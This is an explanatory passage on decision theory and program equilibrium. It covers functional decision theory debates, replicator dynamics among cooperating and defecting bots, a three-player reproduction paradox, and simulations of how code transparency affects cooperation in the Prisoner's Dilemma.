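Heighn's opponent, omnizoid, proposed a more extreme case in which someone creates people who will almost certainly cut off their own legs, even though this greatly harms them and brings them no benefit. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* states the assumptions explicitly: the creator can predict almost perfectly who will do this and creates only those people, and everyone prefers existing with legs to existing without them, and existing without them to not existing. If *s* is almost 1 for people who would cut off their legs and almost 0 for everyone else, a blueprint designer who substantially valued a legless life would choose people who cut off their legs.

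Omnizoid still considers cutting off one's legs clearly irrational. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues that being rational sometimes leaves people worse off if the world is rigged against rational people. Heighn replies that an agent can do something only by having a decision procedure that does it, so choosing the act also means being the kind of agent who does it.

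Programmers can separate the two choices, since they pick the code before it runs. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent to score as much as possible over its lifetime should consider which decisions the agent will face and how well it will do in each. In the notation above, the engineer maximises *s*·*W*. Schwarz denies that this tells an agent what to do once it faces a particular decision, when only *W* is still undetermined.

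Even an engineer shouldn't always accept a lower payoff for a better selection probability. In another of Schwarz's examples, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a ruinous secret. She predicts her victims' reactions extremely reliably, but not infallibly. Schwarz takes functional decision theory to recommend refusing, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed.

Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 from exactly those people she expects to pay, misjudges people with probability ε, and can cause a loss of *R* dollars. Someone who would pay loses 1 − ε dollars on average, and someone who would refuse loses ε·*R*. Refusing is better only if ε is below 1/(*R* + 1). If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. At 99% accuracy, a refuser loses $10,000 on average and a payer loses 99 cents, so the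 engineer should build an agent that pays.

### Evolution as a predictor

*You're in Newcomb's Box* then compares Prometheus with natural selection, which also produces people with certain tendencies. If the comparison holds, anyone who would take only Box B also has a reason to have as many descendants as possible, even by immoral means. The post calls this conclusion repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

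Several commenters replied that evolution doesn't predict anyone's choices. People exist because their ancestors reproduced, and remaining childless doesn't make it less likely that those ancestors did. On this view, *s* is the same whatever a person decides, so it doesn't affect the comparison. One commenter compared the case to a problem much like Nozick's gene story, with smoking in place of the academic career.

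The author answered that something can play the role of a predictor without making predictions. For example, Omega could find the past player who most resembled the current one and fill the box if that player had taken one box. A gene that influences decisions about having children might similarly link a person's choice to her ancestors' choices. Another commenter thought the argument would probably work on a planet where conditions stayed almost the same for a huge number of generations and nobody could pass messages to the future. They gave it much less weight on Earth, where people grow up in conditions very different from their ancestors'.

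## Populations in which payoffs decide which programs are run again

Past payoffs can determine which programs are run again, even if nobody predicts anything. Suppose many programs meet in random pairs, play one game each, and leave copies in proportion to their payoffs. In the previous section, a program's overall expected payoff was its selection probability *s* times its payoff *W* if selected. Here, its payoff in one generation determines its selection probability in the next.

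Game theorists describe such populations with *replicator dynamics*, in which programs that earn more than the average gain share and those that earn less lose share. If a program has share *x* and earns *W* while the average payoff is *A*, its share in the next generation is *x*·*W*/*A*. In continuous time, its share changes at the rate *x*·(*W* − *A*).

### Exact-copy cooperators among defectors

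Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a large population in which a share *x* of the programs are CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. The rest are DefectBots. A CliqueBot meets a copy with probability *x* and gets 2, and otherwise gets 1, so it earns 1 + *x* on average. A DefectBot always earns 1. The population average is

*x*(1 + *x*) + (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*²,

so the CliqueBots' share in the next generation is

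*x*(1 + *x*)/(1 + *x*²).

If CliqueBots make up 10% of the population, they make up about 10.9% in the next generation. Their share grows slowly while they are rare because they seldom meet each other. They take about 95 generations to go from 1% to 10%, then 12 more to become the majority and another five to exceed 90%. A single CliqueBot in a population of DefectBots has no copy to meet, so it earns exactly what they do.

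DefectBots do much worse when they are rare. In a population of 90% CliqueBots and 10% DefectBots, the DefectBots' share falls to about 5.5% in one generation.

### Rival groups of copies

Two kinds of CliqueBot that differ by one space in their source code defect against each other. If their shares of the population are *x* and *y*, they earn 1 + *x* and 1 + *y*, so the larger group grows faster. With 30% of the first kind, 20% of the second and 50% DefectBots, the next shares are about 34.5%, 21.2% and 44.2%. Both kinds gain on the DefectBots at first, but the kind that was more common at the start eventually takes over the whole population.

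A commenter on *Decision Theory Paradox*, a 2011 LessWrong post about a three-player game, used such a pair of programs to show that no program can win in every population. A population of only one kind, whichever it is, can keep out any newcomer, so a program that does well in one population does badly in the other.

The commenter also described a population with no best program. Each program draws a random number and cooperates if its opponent's code contains a whole number larger than the one drawn, so a programmer can always do slightly better by writing a larger number. If the programs also defect against any program outside their own group, they can keep out DefectBots while the number in their code rises from one generation to the next.

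### A defector among cooperators

Wei Dai raised a related problem in a comment on *Identity and quining in UDT*, the post about the anti-Newcomb problem. If most agents in a population are updateless, they reason alike, so each should be willing to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma against a random member. But human programmers are not updateless agents yet, so they might do better to build a different kind of agent that defects against the others.

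If a share *h* of the population cooperates, a programmer gets 2*h* by submitting a cooperator and 1 + 2*h* by submitting a defector. At *h* = 0.9, these payoffs are 1.8 and 2.8. Submitting a defector always yields one point more because the submission doesn't change the population, just as the programmer's choice in the random Newcomb problem didn't change the pool that Omega drew from.

The post's author thought the precursor approach, in which an agent identifies itself by who wrote it, solves the problem correctly. The other players cooperate whatever the precursor writes, so the successor has no reason to cooperate and defects. But the author doubted that the problem was a realistic model of bargaining between agents in different universes, since such agents know whom they are cooperating with. Dai was considering a different case, where two AIs from different civilisations meet in space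 and each chooses whether to build up arms. If only one does, it can conquer the other, and if both do, they waste resources. Dai concluded that if both AIs used the precursor approach, each one's choice would depend on how closely it thought the two designers' decisions were correlated.

Suppose a programmer's choice is correlated with the others', so that a fraction *m* of them will submit whatever kind of program she does. Submitting a cooperator then raises her payoff by 2*m* points and lowers it by 1, so it is worthwhile if *m* is above 1/2. A causal decision theorist would reject this calculation, since the programmer's submission has no effect on the others'. But if every programmer rejects it, they all submit defectors and get 1 point each, instead of the 2 they would get if they all submitted cooperators.

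Dai's programmer keeps her extra point if she submits one program to a population that doesn't change. If successful programs leave copies, the population does change. Suppose a share *x* of the programs cooperate with everyone and the rest always defect. The average payoff is 1 + *x*, so the cooperators' next share is

*x*·2*x*/(1 + *x*) = 2*x*²/(1 + *x*).

If the programs that defectors exploit start at 90% of the population, their share falls to about 85% after one generation and below 10% after seven. The defectors' average payoff stays one point higher than that of the exploited programs, but it drops from 2.8 to about 1.2 as defectors replace them.

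If the other programs read her code, the programmer may gain nothing even in the first game. In a population of DupocBots, which cooperate only after proving that the opponent cooperates, a cooperator gets 2 points and a defector gets 1. The updateless agents in Dai's problem are vulnerable because they cooperate with a random opponent without checking what it is.

### The three-player paradox

Reading the opponents' code may not be enough if a program can't reward one opponent without rewarding the other. In *Decision Theory Paradox*, Omega repeatedly picks three programs at random from a population, wipes their memories, and shows each the other two's source code. Each then privately cooperates or defects. A program that defects gets two "children", near-copies of itself that follow the same decision theory. A program that cooperates gives three children to each of the other two players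 and gets none from its own move. The three original programs do not return to the population, and each one's only goal is to have as many children as possible.

If all three programs cooperate, each gets six children, and if all three defect, each gets two. If two cooperate and one defects, the cooperators get three each and the defector gets eight.

Suppose the population contains only DefectBots and programs that follow timeless decision theory (TDT). When two TDT programs meet a DefectBot, they can both cooperate and get three children each, or both defect and get two each, so they cooperate, even though this gives the DefectBot six children on top of its own two. A TDT program defects only when both other players are DefectBots.

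If a share *x* of the population follows TDT, the average numbers of children are

- 6*x*² + 3·2*x*(1 − *x*) + 2(1 − *x*)² = 2 + 2*x* + 2*x*² for a TDT program;
- 8*x*² + 2(1 − *x*²) = 2 + 6*x*² for a DefectBot.

| Share of TDT programs | Children per TDT program | Children per DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.625 | 2.375 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 4.625 | 5.375 |

TDT programs have more children than DefectBots when they are in the minority and fewer when they are in the majority, so the population settles at half TDT programs and half DefectBots. If instead defecting gives 200 children to oneself and cooperating gives 201 to each of the other players, DefectBots eventually outnumber TDT programs by 100 to 1. When two TDT programs meet a DefectBot under these payoffs, they each gain one more child by both cooperating than by both defecting, but they also give the DefectBot 402.

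CliqueBots do better still because they cooperate only when both other players are CliqueBots. They have as many children as DefectBots, plus four more whenever three CliqueBots meet. In a population of half CliqueBots and half TDT programs, the CliqueBots average 4.5 children and the TDT programs 3.5. According to the post, CliqueBots eventually crowd out both TDT programs and DefectBots, whatever the starting proportions. The claimed paradox is that a simple rule defeats TDT in what looks like a fair game.

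### What the TDT programs were trying to do

Several commenters answered that the TDT programs don't lose. The programs' only goal is to have as many children as possible, and they choose the move that achieves it in each game, but the post measures their success by their share of the population after many generations. One commenter objected that counting the DefectBots' children against the TDT programs turns the dilemma into a zero-sum game. Another replied that the TDT programs would have far more children in the long run if they all became CliqueBots. The response was that their descendants would have more children, but the programs' goal doesn't include their descendants' children.

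The post's author confirmed that this was the intended solution and explained it in a follow-up, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*. If TDT programs cared about distant descendants, they would cooperate only when both other players followed TDT. They would then have 2 + 4*x*² children each on average, while DefectBots would have two.

In an evenly split population, the stricter rule reduces a TDT program's average number of children from 3.5 to 3 and a DefectBot's from 3.5 to 2. The TDT programs' share therefore rises to 60% in the next generation and continues to grow. After three generations, a TDT program has about 42.1 descendants on average, compared with 42.9 under the original rule. After four, it has about 203, compared with 150.

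According to the follow-up, the stricter rule might not be worthwhile if the programs assign a significant probability to Omega ending the game soon, or if they give too little weight to later generations. If Omega gave a reward other than children, the original rule would also be best in the long run, because helping a DefectBot would not put more DefectBots into later games.

TDT programs that care about their descendants can also beat CliqueBots in some mixed populations. Two such programs that meet a CooperateBot could cooperate and get six children each, whereas two CliqueBots in the same position would defect and get five. A commenter argued that the TDT programs would grow in number this way until the CooperateBots died out, and would then outnumber the CliqueBots.

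Another commenter thought the problem was underspecified because the post doesn't make clear whether everyone in the current generation plays before Omega starts on the next. If Omega adds each group's children to the population before drawing the next three players, a program might meet the children of earlier players. It would then have to consider which programs make up the population even if it cared only about its own children, and its best move would depend on its attitude to risk.

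Vladimir Nesov pointed out that TDT wasn't specified well enough to settle whether TDT programs that differ from one another would cooperate. He accepted that in this game, where the TDT programs are interchangeable, they can expect to make the same move.

### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics in the two-player game, with eight programs that start in different proportions. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual defection gives 0 and exploited cooperators lose a point. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four run the opponent's program against something else to see how it behaves:

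- TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its move.
- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a program that copies what its opponent does against MirrorBot.

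When programs could read each other's code in full, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended with every program cooperating in every game. In 955 of them, the survivors were CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. DupocBot survived in all 1,000 and made up at least 15% of the final population each time. None of the starting populations included CliqueBot.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but a few DupocBots are enough to upset it. If a share *x* of the population are DupocBots and the rest are DefectBots, each DupocBot earns 2*x* on average and each DefectBot earns nothing. In another equilibrium, which no simulated population settled into, half the programs are CooperateBots, a third are OBots and a sixth are EBots, and both players cooperate in 11 out of 18 games.

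The three surviving programs all cooperate with one another and earn 2 points, so selection favours none of them. Their proportions still matter if defectors can return. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so it averages more than 2 once CooperateBots exceed two thirds of the population. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and nothing from DupocBot, so it can spread if there are more than twice as many TitForTatBots as DupocBots. The population can keep out both defectors only if DupocBots make up at least a ninth of it.

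Adding two more programs reduced the share of starting populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. One of them, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with everything except DupocBot, so DefectBot gets 3 from it while DupocBot gets nothing. The other defects only against CupodBot. Most of the remaining populations were still defecting at the end of the longest run. DupocBot had become so rare in them that it almost never met a copy of itself, and it recovered very slowly, much like the CliqueBots that started at 1%. When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and a program that uses the corresponding test for defection, every population cooperated again.

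These results assume that DupocBot can't find short proofs that certain searches fail, but whether it can is still an open question. If it can, it also cooperates with DBot and EBot, and 95.9% of the populations with the original eight programs reach full cooperation.

### Knowing only part of the opponent's code

Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much each program learns about its opponent. A program receives the probability that it is facing each of eight possible opponents, instead of its opponent's source code. It cooperates if the probability that it is facing a program it would cooperate with is at least α, which they call its caution. With no information, each opponent has a probability of 1/8. DupocBot would cooperate with three of the eight, for a total probability of 0.375, so it defects if α is 0.5.

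Transparency here is the fraction of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the information given to a program removes. At 0, the information reveals nothing about the opponent's identity, and at 1, it identifies the opponent exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 supplies 1.44 bits on average.

The probabilities came from one of two measures of similarity. With *behavioural* information, a program has trouble telling apart opponents that make the same moves against most of the eight programs. With *syntactic* information, it has trouble telling apart opponents whose code has a similar structure. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

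| Caution α | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At and above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was always an equilibrium too. With behavioural information and α = 0.8, for example, every population ended in defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, such as 0.34 to 0.37 at α = 0.9. In those ranges, the proportions of four programs kept cycling, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

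The sharp thresholds also depend on the assumption about short proofs. If DupocBot can find short proofs, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear before the upper range begins.

More information doesn't help if defectors can avoid revealing what they will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for any game in which both players have "undetectable deviations". A player has them if, for any program he might submit and any information it might receive, he could submit another that looks the same to his opponent but makes whatever move he wants. When both players have them, the equilibria in which neither player randomises lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game without visible code, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

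Suppose an opponent can only test a program on a fixed list of inputs. If the real game's input isn't on the list, a programmer can write a program that cooperates on every listed input and defects in the real game. Its test results are the same as those of a program that also cooperates in the real game, so the opponent can't punish the defection. An opponent that reads the full source code can distinguish the two programs, and one like DupocBot will defect against the program that defects.
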